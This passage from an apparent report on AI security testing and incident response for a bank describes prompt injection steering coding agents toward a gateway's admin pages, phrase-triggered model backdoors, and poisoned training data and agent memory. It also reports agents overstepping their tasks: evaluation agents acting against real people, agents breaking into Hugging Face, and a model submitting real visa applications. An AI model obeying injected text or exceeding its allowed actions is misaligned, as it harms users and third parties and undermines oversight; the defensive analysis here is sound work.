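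The category "an agent obeys outside text" is much broader than "an attacker reads stored keys". Testers can check most of the ways to read a key from one gateway, but not every sentence that might mislead a model, so a good result on the agent test covers less of the risk.

### Retiring tests and keeping old attacks

The bank should take a red-team test off its regular schedule when it removes the target system, closes the whole attack path or can find the same fault with less effort. For example, once the coding agents' machines can no longer reach the gateway's management pages, testers needn't spend days looking for text that sends an agent there. A simple automated check can confirm every night that the connection is still blocked.

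The bank should keep the old attacks as regression checks to show whether a fault has come back. An engineer may reopen a network connection to solve an unrelated problem, or a provider's new model may follow a malicious instruction that the previous one ignored. Running the old attacks takes little time. If the collection becomes too large, the bank can run a sample at each change and the rest at the weekend.

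If a check has passed for a year, the defence may be working or the check may be broken. For example, if someone has renamed the tool that the attack calls, the attack would fail against any agent. A few times a year, the bank should run each check against a copy of the system with the defence switched off. If the attack still fails, the check needs repair.

Reports to the board should make clear that a pass covers only these old attacks.

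### Attacks that nobody has reported

Critics of intelligence-led testing object that threat reports describe attacks that have already happened and been detected, so defenders who copy those attacks in their tests prepare for past attackers rather than current ones.

MITRE identified seven new techniques while investigating a single agent, so a bank that had tested only the techniques in the previous version of the catalogue would have missed them. The ranking formula makes this problem worse because an attack without reports tends to get a low frequency, so its test never reaches the top of the list.

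But attackers also reuse old methods. The people who attacked the Langflow decoys used a new flaw to do familiar things, such as reading settings, copying passwords and sending them to a server they controlled. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, the most common techniques hardly changed over a year. If the bank stopped testing against reported attacks and tested only against imagined ones, it would be left exposed to the methods that most attackers use.

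It is better to keep some of the testers' time, perhaps a fifth, for tests outside the ranking. They can try ATLAS techniques labelled "feasible", attacks from recent research papers and ideas from the developers who know the system best. They can also start from a harm, such as the assistant revealing another customer's address, and work backwards to how someone could cause it. The share is a matter of judgement. A bank with an unusual AI system should set aside more, because it can learn less from other victims' experience. A bank that runs a standard gateway with known flaws should fix those before paying for exploratory testing.

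The reserve needs protection because testing in response to an urgent report will always seem a better use of the time. The bank could let intelligence-triggered tests take days from the scheduled exercises but not from the reserve.

### What the rules on AI require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, although the general duty seems broad enough to cover it. It sets no testing interval, but it requires appropriate cybersecurity throughout a system's life, so a company that tested only once, before release, would probably struggle to show that it had complied.

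These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, so a bank that builds AI for lending decisions in the EU should prepare for the earlier date. Customer-service assistants and coding agents like the bank's are probably not high-risk.

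The companies that supply the bank's models may already have to test them. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The Act's *Recital 114* says providers should evaluate models particularly before first releasing them, using their own testers or independent ones as appropriate.

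A voluntary code of practice sets out one way for these providers to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code combines scheduled and triggered tests. Providers that sign the code run light evaluations at trigger points they define, for instance by time, computing power used in training or the number of people with access. They carry out a full assessment before release, and again if something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. One example is a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model", so an incident at one company may oblige another to reassess its own model. For their most capable models, providers must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed.

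The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the provider has searched and found no one qualified. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. To check the security of their own systems, providers commit to "frequent red-teaming", outside reviews and rewards for people who report flaws, but the chapter gives no interval for the red-teaming. The code's evaluations concern large-scale dangers such as major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A provider can meet all these commitments with a model that a fraudster could still manipulate through the bank's assistant, so they can't replace the bank's own tests.

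ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is closer to the bank's needs because it covers AI systems in use as well as models. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to do the same. Its 13 principles include "conduct appropriate testing and evaluation" and maintaining regular security updates. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. The standard builds on the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity and on guidelines from the UK and US cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

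Only harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal create a legal presumption that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act, and ETSI's standard isn't one of them. European Parliament Research reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The bank can use ETSI's principles as a checklist, but it will have to justify its own testing intervals based on its risks and how quickly its systems change.

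## Updating response and recovery plans

A response plan sets out what an organisation does during an attack, and a recovery plan sets out how it gets its services back. Suppose the bank's existing plan for its AI gateway has three steps: restart the server, install the latest update and replace the three provider keys. The LiteLLM intruders that Microsoft investigated would still have had access after all three, because they had added their own login key and scheduled their programs to run again. The bank's red-team test exposed another problem when the analyst who saw the alert closed it as a software update.

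### Detecting and isolating

In Microsoft's case, the earliest strong sign was the gateway process starting a command shell, which it has no reason to do while passing requests to models. An administrator might occasionally trigger an alert for this, but Microsoft is more confident when the gateway also reads secrets and contacts an unfamiliar address.

The bank can base its new rules on that combination. A single sign goes to an analyst, who has 15 minutes to escalate it. If several appear together, the network automatically blocks the gateway's outside traffic except to the three model providers. This disrupts almost nothing, because the gateway has no other legitimate reason to contact the internet.

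Response needs to be fast because intruders move quickly. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites one security firm's finding that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. The analyst in the bank's test also took 29 minutes to close the alert. The FBI advises organisations to decide in advance which protections act automatically and who can act without waiting for approval. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA has also issued guidance on faster containment.

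Shutting the gateway down completely is a harder decision because it also stops the assistant and the coding agents. If an automatic shutdown halved the £2 million loss from a compromise, it would save about £93,000 a year at 0.093 compromises a year. If each false alarm stopped 400 developers from working for half an hour, at £60 an hour each, it would cost £12,000, and about eight false alarms a year would cancel the saving. The bank might therefore leave this decision to the monitoring team's duty manager, who can make it at any hour without calling anyone.

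The duty manager should disconnect the server from the network but leave it running. Wiz saw a cryptocurrency miner that kept running in memory after its installation files were gone, and a restart would have erased that evidence.

### Replacing every key

In the test, the decoy key left the bank a minute before the alert appeared. Isolation cannot recover stolen keys, so the new plan treats every secret the gateway could read as stolen.

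| Secret | What a thief could do with it | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Three provider keys | Run models at the bank's expense from anywhere | Cancel them with each provider and check the usage records |
| Gateway master key | Administer the gateway and issue new virtual keys | Create a new one on the rebuilt server |
| Virtual keys | Send requests as if from the assistant or a developer | Cancel them all and reissue them, with a spending limit for each team |
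| Database password | Read the gateway's records directly | Change it and end all open sessions |
| Tokens for connected tools | Reach the systems behind those tools | Cancel them in each of those systems |

Once the gateway is offline, no legitimate application can use the old provider keys, so the bank gains nothing by waiting to cancel them. Waiting could be expensive, since the worst day that Mandiant reported had more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges, or over $4,000 an hour.

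The attacker in Microsoft's RAGFlow case installed an add-on that copied each provider key as somebody entered it. Staff should therefore create replacement keys on a clean computer, keep them in a separate secrets store and never enter them on the compromised server.

Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list, before an incident, every key, service account and token an AI system uses. A team that starts the list during an attack will probably miss something, such as a token a developer added for one experiment. Saul also recommends a single decision tree showing what staff can isolate without breaking other services.

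### Checking for lasting access

Investigators should check the places where Microsoft found attackers' changes: the service account's login keys, scheduled tasks, programs named after ordinary Linux services, files locked against changes and the application's start-up files.

These checks show what the attacker did, but they are a poor way to clean a server, because staff can remove only what they find. The bank should build a new server from a trusted installation and keep the old disk as evidence.

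The bank can't replace the database as easily, because it needs the records. Microsoft saw intruders copy records but did not report that they changed any. The bank should still compare the database with a backup from before the intrusion, looking for new virtual keys, new users and changed provider addresses, which could send customers' conversations through the attacker's computer. Last night's backup may be too recent, because the first probe of the RAGFlow server came several days before the attacker's code ran there.

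### Fallback, restoration and reopening

While engineers rebuild the gateway, the bank needs a fallback service with a separate server, database and keys. If the attack came through a tampered package, the newest software version may be infected, while an older one may contain flaws that attackers already use. The bank can avoid choosing between them by connecting the assistant directly to one provider, using a spare key that the gateway never held. In this mode, the assistant answers only from the bank's own documents, staff handle anything that involves an account, and the coding agents stay off.

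Once the new gateway is ready, engineers reconnect one application at a time, so that if something suspicious happens they know which connection to examine. Before the gateway fully reopens, the bank checks that:

- every old key fails, both with the providers and on the gateway
- the new server's files match the trusted installation
- an analyst escalates a simulated key theft within 15 minutes
- the providers' records show no unexplained requests in the 48 hours after the keys changed.

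The UK's AI Security Institute faced a similar decision. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its evaluation work. The bank can also set its conditions early, because managers who choose them after a week of complaints about a missing service will be tempted to choose easy ones.

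### When a clean copy is hard to identify

A gateway is fairly easy to restore because the bank can get a trusted copy of the software. Models, training data and an agent's stored memory are harder to restore because the damage may be older than the backup or look like normal content.

| Damaged asset | What a comparison with an older copy shows | What may remain hidden | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
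| Model weights | Whether anyone has changed the file since the copy | A backdoor that entered during training | Return to a version from before the attacker had access, or retrain |
| Training data | Which examples someone added or altered | Poisoned examples that were there from the start | Remove everything from the suspect source, then retrain |
| Agent memory | Which notes are new | Malicious notes among legitimate ones | Return to an earlier date and restore only notes with a trusted source |

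A matching hash shows that two model files are identical, but not that either is safe. Testing the model's answers may also miss a backdoor that responds only to a certain phrase, because even 3,000 normal answers to prompts without that phrase would not reveal it. To work out which version came before the attack, the owner needs a record of when each version was trained, what data it was trained on and who had access to it.

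Inspecting a sample of the training data is also weak protection. Suppose an attacker has altered 200 of a million examples. Reviewers who read 1,000 at random have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one. If they read 10,000, the chance rises to about 86%, but they would find only about two of the 200. It is more practical to record where each batch came from and discard the whole batch if its source is suspect. Any model already trained on that batch needs replacing too.

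Some agents save notes between tasks and update them daily. If an attacker planted a note on the 10th and the bank notices on the 24th, restoring the backup from the 9th also deletes two weeks of useful notes. Keeping the newer notes is risky because the agent may have written some of them after reading the malicious one. If a log shows what the agent read before writing each note, staff can find and remove the affected ones. Without a log, the bank should clear its coding agents' memory completely. Developers would lose some convenience, but the code is stored elsewhere. The bank should also check the settings files in each project, where TeamPCP's malware has hidden changes.

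The assistant's retrieval store is easier to repair. The bank can rebuild it from its own approved documents and leave out web pages and customers' uploads until someone has checked them.

### Recovery targets and the loss of a provider

A recovery time target is the longest a service may be unavailable. A recovery point target is how much recent data the organisation can afford to lose. The bank might choose:

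| Service | Recovery time | What continues meanwhile | Recovery point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer assistant | 2 hours, in reduced form | Staff answer customers | Conversations in progress |
| AI gateway | 1 day | The assistant's direct connection to one provider | One day of settings |
| Coding agents | 2 days | Developers write code without them | Notes since the last trusted copy |

The bank also needs a plan for losing a model provider, whether through a technical failure, a dispute or a suspension after a thief misuses the bank's account. Having three providers helps only if the other two can take over. If one provider normally handles 60% of requests, losing it would leave the others with two and a half times their usual traffic. That may exceed their usage limits, so the bank should ask for higher limits in advance.

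A replacement model may also be less secure. The bank has accepted that a set of hidden instructions works on its coding agent 1% of the time. If the same instructions succeed in 15 of 300 attempts (5%) with the replacement model, the bank should remove some of the agent's permissions when it switches. It can run these trials in advance and record the result in the plan.

Investigators may depend on a model provider too. In a self-assessment for companies, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks what would happen if a provider refused to process a company's evidence during an incident. A model's safeguards could plausibly cause such a refusal, since investigators analysing malware can look like criminals writing it. SANS also asks whether the company could switch, without going through procurement, to computing capacity it controls.

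### Exercises based on current attacks

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US non-profit investor that works with intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. In the second exercise of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and operators of essential services helped test a draft playbook for government and industry.

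The bank can build an hour's exercise from recent attacks:

| Minute | What the facilitator announces | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gateway has started a command shell and contacted an unknown address | Who can isolate it? |
| 10 | A provider sees 17 requests per second from outside the bank | Cancel one key or all of them? |
| 20 | The provider suspends the bank's account | Does the fallback use the same provider? |
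| 30 | The investigators' AI model refuses to examine the attacker's program | What can they use instead? |
| 40 | The gateway's maker says somebody tampered with its latest version | Is the rebuilt server safe? |
| 50 | A regulator asks whether the attacker read customers' conversations | Which logs would show this? |

SANS suggests two harder variations: a second serious incident in the same week, and a break-in caused by a supplier's own testing. The latter became a realistic possibility when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For that case, the plan should cover whom to call at the supplier, what records to request and what the bank owes its customers.

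Staff need to practise some steps as well as discuss them. They may say that they can cancel all three provider keys in ten minutes when only one person has the right login. A timed drill with decoy keys would reveal this. The analysts should replace the exercise's events as new reports arrive so that staff don't prepare only for last year's attack.

### The October 2026 practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say some may also apply to organisations that deploy them. NSA (2026) urges all organisations using such systems to adopt the practices.

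Outside attacks are a different subject. The agencies count an agent that follows a prompt injection, or a model with a deliberate backdoor, as instructed. But the practices rely on ordinary security work, so most of them carry over:

| Practice | Use against an outside attacker |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and implement technical controls | Carries over, including minimal access and a strict list of permitted addresses. Instructions that tell an agent its limits won't restrain an intruder |
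| 2. Build readiness | Carries over, including drills, severity scores and a channel for warnings from outsiders |
| 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Carries over, if the bank also watches the gateway and its keys |
| 4. Validate and secure monitors | Carries over, since intruders also try to avoid or disable monitoring |
| 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Carries over |
| 6. Mitigate and shut down activity | Only partly enough, because stopping an agent doesn't stop a thief with a copied key |
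| 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Needs adapting: the bank must check that the intruder is gone |
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Carries over to customers and model providers |
| 9. Notify government | Carries over, but the bank also has legal duties |
| 10. Share information publicly | Carries over, once publication no longer helps the attacker |

The distinction between the two kinds of incident may not help in the first hour. If a coding agent suddenly contacts the gateway's management pages, it may have obeyed text in a project file or found the route itself while trying to finish a task. The bank should isolate the agent either way and save everything it read, so investigators can work out the cause later.

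The agencies also define a near miss as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The bank could apply this idea to attacks. If an engineer leaves the gateway's management pages open to the internet for a weekend and nobody gets in, the bank should still find out why no alarm sounded.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance cautions against relying only on AI to monitor other AI and recommends involving executives more in decisions to pause or restart a project. The bank could have an executive approve reopening the gateway after reading the results of the checks, because an engineer under pressure to restore the service should not make that decision alone.

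### What NIST learned from its workshop

On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. In its report on the workshop, NIST identifies areas for future work: updating its incident response guidelines, helping model developers prepare, improving monitoring and the collection of evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. This list comes from problems that participants raised and does not measure how well organisations respond.

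The guidelines are *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). In an abstract NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Saul argues that companies are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their response plans. Saul considers the traditional phases of incident response sound but wants each one rethought for attacks on models, training pipelines and agents.

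Unclear responsibility is probably the bank's most practical problem. If a thief uses the bank's key, the provider sees the requests and the bank gets the bill, and each may expect the other to act. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. That doesn't settle who is responsible for shared areas such as provider accounts, where the bank guards the key but the provider can detect its misuse. The contract should name someone on each side who can cancel a key at night.

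### Whom to tell, and when

The bank will have to tell several groups at different times:

| Recipient | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Which keys to cancel and when the theft may have begun | Immediately |
| Financial supervisors | Effects on services and customers, and progress with repairs | Promptly in the UK; DORA sets fixed deadlines in the EU |
| Data protection authority | What personal data the attacker may have reached | Within 72 hours of learning of a breach that is likely to put people at risk |
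| Affected customers | What happened to their data and how to protect themselves | Without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
| The software's maker | Technical details of any new flaw | As soon as the bank can describe it |
| Other banks in the sharing group | The method, traces and effective defences | Within a day, even if incomplete |

DORA requires a bank to send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. The bank must then send an update within 72 hours of the first notification and a final report within a month of the update. The bank may not know the cause by the first deadline, so its template should have separate spaces for facts, suspicions and open questions.

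The United States is still writing some of its rules. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reported in late September that rules under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act were likely to move forward soon but that important details remained uncertain. A bank with US operations should therefore recheck its list of deadlines every few months.

AI developers face separate disclosure demands. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice government form. When the form failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and assigned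 a defence official to design the process. This demand doesn't cover the bank, but it may lead the bank's providers to report problems faster.

### Why firms hold back

A company that reports an attack pays for lawyers and staff time and risks damage to its reputation, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose the bank would spend £50,000 on preparing and sharing a detailed account, and each of the other 39 members of its sharing group would avoid £5,000 in expected losses. The others would gain £195,000 in total, but the bank would recover none of its £50,000. It has a reason to share only if it expects the others to do the same.

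Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes this argument about leading AI developers. Mengesha adds that companies prefer vague plans because fixed triggers limit managers' freedom and weaken the company's position with regulators and competitors. Triggers can also be wrong, and too many false alarms make people stop listening, while triggers that fail to activate let harm continue.

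Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would file "if-then" plans before a crisis. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. An organisation could lose a financial bond if it failed to act. Parts of this proposal have precedents. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents. AI incidents are harder to classify, and the registry would need an authority that could check whether organisations kept their promises. Detailed plans could also help attackers, although Mengesha would allow access to the plans to be restricted.

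A sharing group could try a smaller version now, in which members agree to warn the rest within 24 hours of confirming the theft of a provider key. They would make this promise while none of them had an incident to hide, and a manager who later wanted to stay silent would have to break it.

### Turning the bank's incident into intelligence for others

In its first warning, the bank should describe how the intruder got in, what they took, which software version it was running and what traces other members can look for. It should leave out customers' data and working keys, and say which claims are still guesses. In a later report, it can add the confirmed cause, the defences that worked and the mistakes in its response.

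The bank should also say how many gateways it runs and how long it had run them before the attack, so that other members can estimate how often such attacks happen. It should also explain how it was exposed. If the intruder came through a tampered package on a developer's machine, members who have closed their management pages to the internet will know that doing so did not protect the bank. They can raise their risk estimates, start their next test from a developer's machine and check whether their plans would replace every key.

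## Checking whether the intelligence improves the programme

No published study seems to have compared organisations that plan with threat intelligence against similar ones that plan without it. The case for intelligence therefore rests mostly on reasoning, such as the argument that a bank should test its defences first against the attacks criminals use. That argument fails if the intelligence is late or misses most attacks, or if nobody at the bank acts on it. Researchers have measured delays and gaps in intelligence about ordinary computer systems, and an organisation can measure its own use of intelligence.

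### Overlap, coverage and delay

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious network addresses and eight feeds of malicious file hashes, using data collected between December 2017 and July 2018 from public lists, a sharing platform run by Facebook and commercial services. Feeds covering the same type of threat mostly had few addresses in common, though they would have shared many if they had covered it well. Among feeds of computers that scan the internet for weaknesses, 73% of addresses appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for computers that guess passwords and over 97% for the other four categories, which included spam and botnets.

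When an address appears in only one feed, that feed may be unusually good, or all the feeds may miss a lot. Li and colleagues tested this with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that records whoever contacts them. In three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together contained less than 2% of them. The feeds contained about 10% of the heavy scanners, those that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

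Most feeds listed a typical scanner one to three days after the network telescope first detected it, and the slowest took almost nine days. Some feeds also listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, so a company that blocked every listed address would have cut its staff off from legitimate services. Data from 2016 showed much the same results.

Expensive feeds have similar gaps. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI*, studied two leading vendors through one of their customers. Services of this kind cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 threat actors, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those actors, depending on the type, appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second to list it was about a month behind the first on average, although this result is based on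 only 44 indicators.

Comparing two threat feeds can give a rough estimate of each one's coverage. Across all the topics researchers compared, one vendor listed 13% of the other's indicators, and the other listed 1.3% of the first's. If the vendors searched independently, these percentages would estimate the share of all indicators that each one finds. The estimates are probably too low, because vendors watch different customers' networks and so see different parts of an attacker's activity. Even so, a customer of either vendor shouldn't take a quiet feed as a sign of safety.

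For *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues built a system to measure the volume, timeliness, coverage and quality of publicly shared intelligence in the STIX format. They note that few studies have examined how effectively such data helps to mitigate attacks.

All three studies concern ordinary computer systems, and nobody seems to have made comparable measurements for AI. Krawczyk and colleagues found so few documented cases of malicious models that they called the coverage very limited, but they did not measure overlap or delay. Such a study would be hard to design because a network telescope relies on scanners contacting addresses at random, whereas hidden instructions reach only the agent that reads them.

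The existing studies also mostly measure lists of addresses and hashes rather than reports about attackers' methods, for which a month's delay would often do less harm. The bank can't apply the 2% figure to reports about AI gateways, but it should expect its sources to miss many attacks.

### How buyers judge what they pay for

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals whose organisations bought threat intelligence. The buyers worried little about attacks a feed might miss and much more about their analysts' time. They preferred small, carefully selected feeds because these raised fewer false alarms. All 14 valued context that helped them understand an alert. Only six had defined criteria for evaluating a source, and one research manager relied on "just a feeling of the analysts".

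The buyers' preference for small feeds is partly sensible, since an alarm that nobody has time to investigate doesn't stop any attacks. But a feed may be small because the vendor sees little, and few of the buyers had a way to check this.

One bank found a good way to test vendors. It asked four of them what they knew about an advanced attacker it had already observed. One vendor knew nothing, another had a theory that contradicted the bank's evidence, and two were right. The bank repeated the exercise a few times and then kept working with those two. The invented bank could do the same after its next incident by asking each supplier about the intruder before revealing what its own investigators found.

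### What supervisors publish about threat-led tests

The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics in the 13 CBEST assessments of 2025, or about 36 per assessment. It did not publish the number of failed attempts, so the count doesn't give a success rate. The weaknesses were mostly familiar, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, excessive permissions and helpdesks that did little to verify callers. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) lists many of the same problems, and adds that some firms detected the testers but failed to contain them.

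This repetition could mean that firms don't learn from each other's tests, or that a new set of firms starts from the same place each year. Supervisors could tell the difference by publishing results for firms they have tested more than once.

Less is public about TIBER tests, and there seems to be no EU-wide public summary like the one for CBEST. The ECB expects the people involved to keep the tests secret, which makes it easier for a bank to be frank about its failures. In its *TIBER Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), the ECB asks each bank to record which flags the testers captured and missed, what the defenders detected, what help the testers needed and why the attacks succeeded. Researchers would want these data, but the Dutch central bank's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Format* (2026) allows a bank to share the summary only with relevant people inside the institution, the authority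 and any other test teams involved.

Even detailed results would show that testers found weaknesses, but not that repairs prevented attacks. If a bank fixes a fault and no attack follows, the repair may have stopped a criminal, or no criminal may have been interested. The results also do not show how much the intelligence contributed, because a standard security checklist would also have covered weak passwords and missing updates. A threat-led test adds more when it shows how several ordinary faults combine into a route to an important service, and whether the defenders notice someone using that route.

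*Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an effect, but it studies the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test rather than intelligence. The ECB asked 109 large banks how they would recover from a hypothetical severe attack. After it announced the test, banks that had been spending less on security than the researchers' model predicted increased their spending by about 81% relative to the others. The number of significant attacks they reported roughly halved relative to the others.

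The result for attacks is much less certain than the one for spending. A simpler before-and-after comparison of successful attacks found no clear difference between the two groups, and the researchers could not rule out that banks had changed what they reported. Some of the low spenders might also have caught up without a stress test, because an unusually low figure is often followed by a more normal one.

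The increase in spending came mostly from low spenders that received the most supervisory attention. A firm that improves after a threat-led test may likewise be responding to its supervisor, and might have improved just as much after a test that used no intelligence.

### Measures the bank can keep

The bank can't count the attacks it prevented, but it can check whether reports lead to decisions, tests and better defences.

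| Measure | Formula | One way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to decision | Date of the decision − date the report arrived (median) | Record "keep monitoring" as a decision on the first day |
| Time from decision to completed test | Date the testers deliver results − date of the decision to test (median) | Shrink the test until it fits the deadline |
| Share of relevant techniques tested | Relevant techniques tested in the past year ÷ all relevant techniques | Remove the difficult techniques from the list |
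| Share of tests that changed a control | Tests that led to a change confirmed by a retest ÷ completed tests | Test only systems that everyone knows are weak |
| Incidents that intelligence should have foreseen | Incidents whose method appeared in a credible report early enough for the bank to act ÷ all incidents | Describe each method so narrowly that no earlier report matches |

Suppose 24 reports in one year were relevant to the bank's intelligence requirements. Managers made a decision on 18 of them, in a median of six days. The other six have been waiting for months. If the median leaves those out, managers can keep it low by ignoring difficult reports. If the bank includes them at their current age, the median might be nine days. The bank should also report urgent software flaws separately, because a median of nine days could hide a missed 12-hour deadline. It should do the same for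 tests that were ordered but not finished.

If the bank has tested 22 of 40 relevant techniques, its share is 55%. Removing 12 difficult techniques from the list would raise the share to 79% without any new tests, so someone outside the testing team should approve removals. The bank should also record how thoroughly it tested each technique, because 30 failed prompt injections would otherwise count as much as 3,000.

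One measure is the share of red-team and intelligence-triggered tests, excluding automated checks, that lead to a better control. A share near 100% would suggest that the bank tests only what it already knows is broken. A share near zero could mean that its defences are excellent, that it is testing the wrong things or that nobody acts on the results. If four of the year's ten tests led to a better control, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so an increase to six the next year may be luck.

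The last measure is the most closely tied to harm. If the bank had five incidents and near misses, and credible reports had described the method behind two of them in time, the share is 40%. The bank should check whether it had those reports. It needs faster decisions if a report was sitting in an analyst's inbox, and better sources if it never collected the report. An independent reviewer should make these judgements, since analysts have an interest in calling an attack unforeseeable. The measure leaves out any attack that the bank failed to notice.

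None of these measures shows whether reports make the bank's forecasts more accurate. The bank can check this with the Brier score, because its analysts record their estimates before and after each report. For each forecast, they subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability they gave, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares over all forecasts, and a lower score is better.

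Suppose reports led the analysts to raise 13 forecasts from 10% to 31%, as in the example of the criminal group that might target banks. If four of the events happened, the higher forecasts improved the score from 0.26 to 0.21. If only one happened, they worsened it from 0.07 to 0.13, which means the analysts trusted such reports too much. Analysts could improve their scores by forecasting only easy questions, so the managers who need the answers should choose the questions.

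### Signs of a failing programme

Reports that nobody acts on are the clearest sign of failure. The bank can ask each recipient which report last changed what they did. It can also stop sending a routine summary for a month, while still passing on urgent warnings, and see whether anyone asks about it. Some sources do more harm than good; one head of security operations told Bouwman and colleagues that a paid source had "negative value" because it produced so many false alarms.

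Tests prompted by headlines are harder to recognise, because each one seems reasonable at the time. The bank can look for them by comparing the tests it ran with the ranking it made beforehand. For example, the bank might have postponed the gateway test, worth about £7,400 per tester-day, to test for poisoned training data, worth £250, in the week that newspapers covered a poisoning attack. Unless new evidence had changed the ranking, the bank chose that test because of the news coverage.

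Risk scores that never change are another warning sign. If the estimated frequency of gateway compromise is still 0.05 per year after twelve months of reports, the reports may have contained nothing new, or nobody may have updated the estimate. Analysts can show which happened by writing "no change" and the reason whenever they review a report that doesn't alter the estimate.

Scores that are always above target are also suspect. In the 2025 CBEST round, firms rated their own threat intelligence above target in all four areas of a standard assessment. They rated themselves lowest on planning and setting requirements, and the Bank of England warned that their intelligence might not match what their businesses needed. They rated themselves highest on intelligence operations, which had been among the weakest areas in the previous round. Firms may have improved, but the change could also have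 come from a different group of firms rating themselves.

A programme is also failing if the same fault returns in test after test. The Bank of England observes that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. For example, a bank might replace a password that testers found in a shared folder, then find another one there the next year because developers still have nowhere better to keep passwords.

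### What a small organisation can do

A 20-person accountancy firm that rents one AI assistant doesn't need a threat intelligence programme. Under the UK government's 5% guideline, it would need a security budget of $2 million to justify even a $100,000 subscription. Staff cost more. A team leader at one bank told Bouwman and colleagues that an intelligence team of six or seven, with its tools, costs €1 million to €1.5 million a year. Another interviewee, a manager at a Japanese research institute, thought free sources should be enough for the security team of a medium-sized company.

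The firm should start with a list of its AI accounts, access keys and connected tools. It can put a spending limit on each key, require a second login step for each account and remove any tool that the assistant doesn't need. These measures would limit the damage from many recorded attacks, and the firm can take them without knowing who the attackers are.

The firm can then give one person an hour a month to read security notices from its AI suppliers and decide whether to install an update, replace a key or switch off a feature. Urgent notices should reach that person by email, since a monthly check would be too slow for a flaw that attackers exploit within a day. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service called Early Warning, which notifies organisations of malicious activity affecting them. It also runs CISP, a confidential platform where organisations can share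 information about threats. Early Warning probably won't detect a hidden instruction or a stolen key in use elsewhere, so the firm also needs to watch its AI bill.

Once a year, the firm can time how long it takes to cancel and replace a key. It can also copy a few hidden instructions from published examples into a test document and see what the assistant does with an invented client's data. If the assistant fails, the firm has a good reason to restrict it, though a pass would prove little. The firm needs only two measures: days to install an urgent update and minutes to cancel a key.

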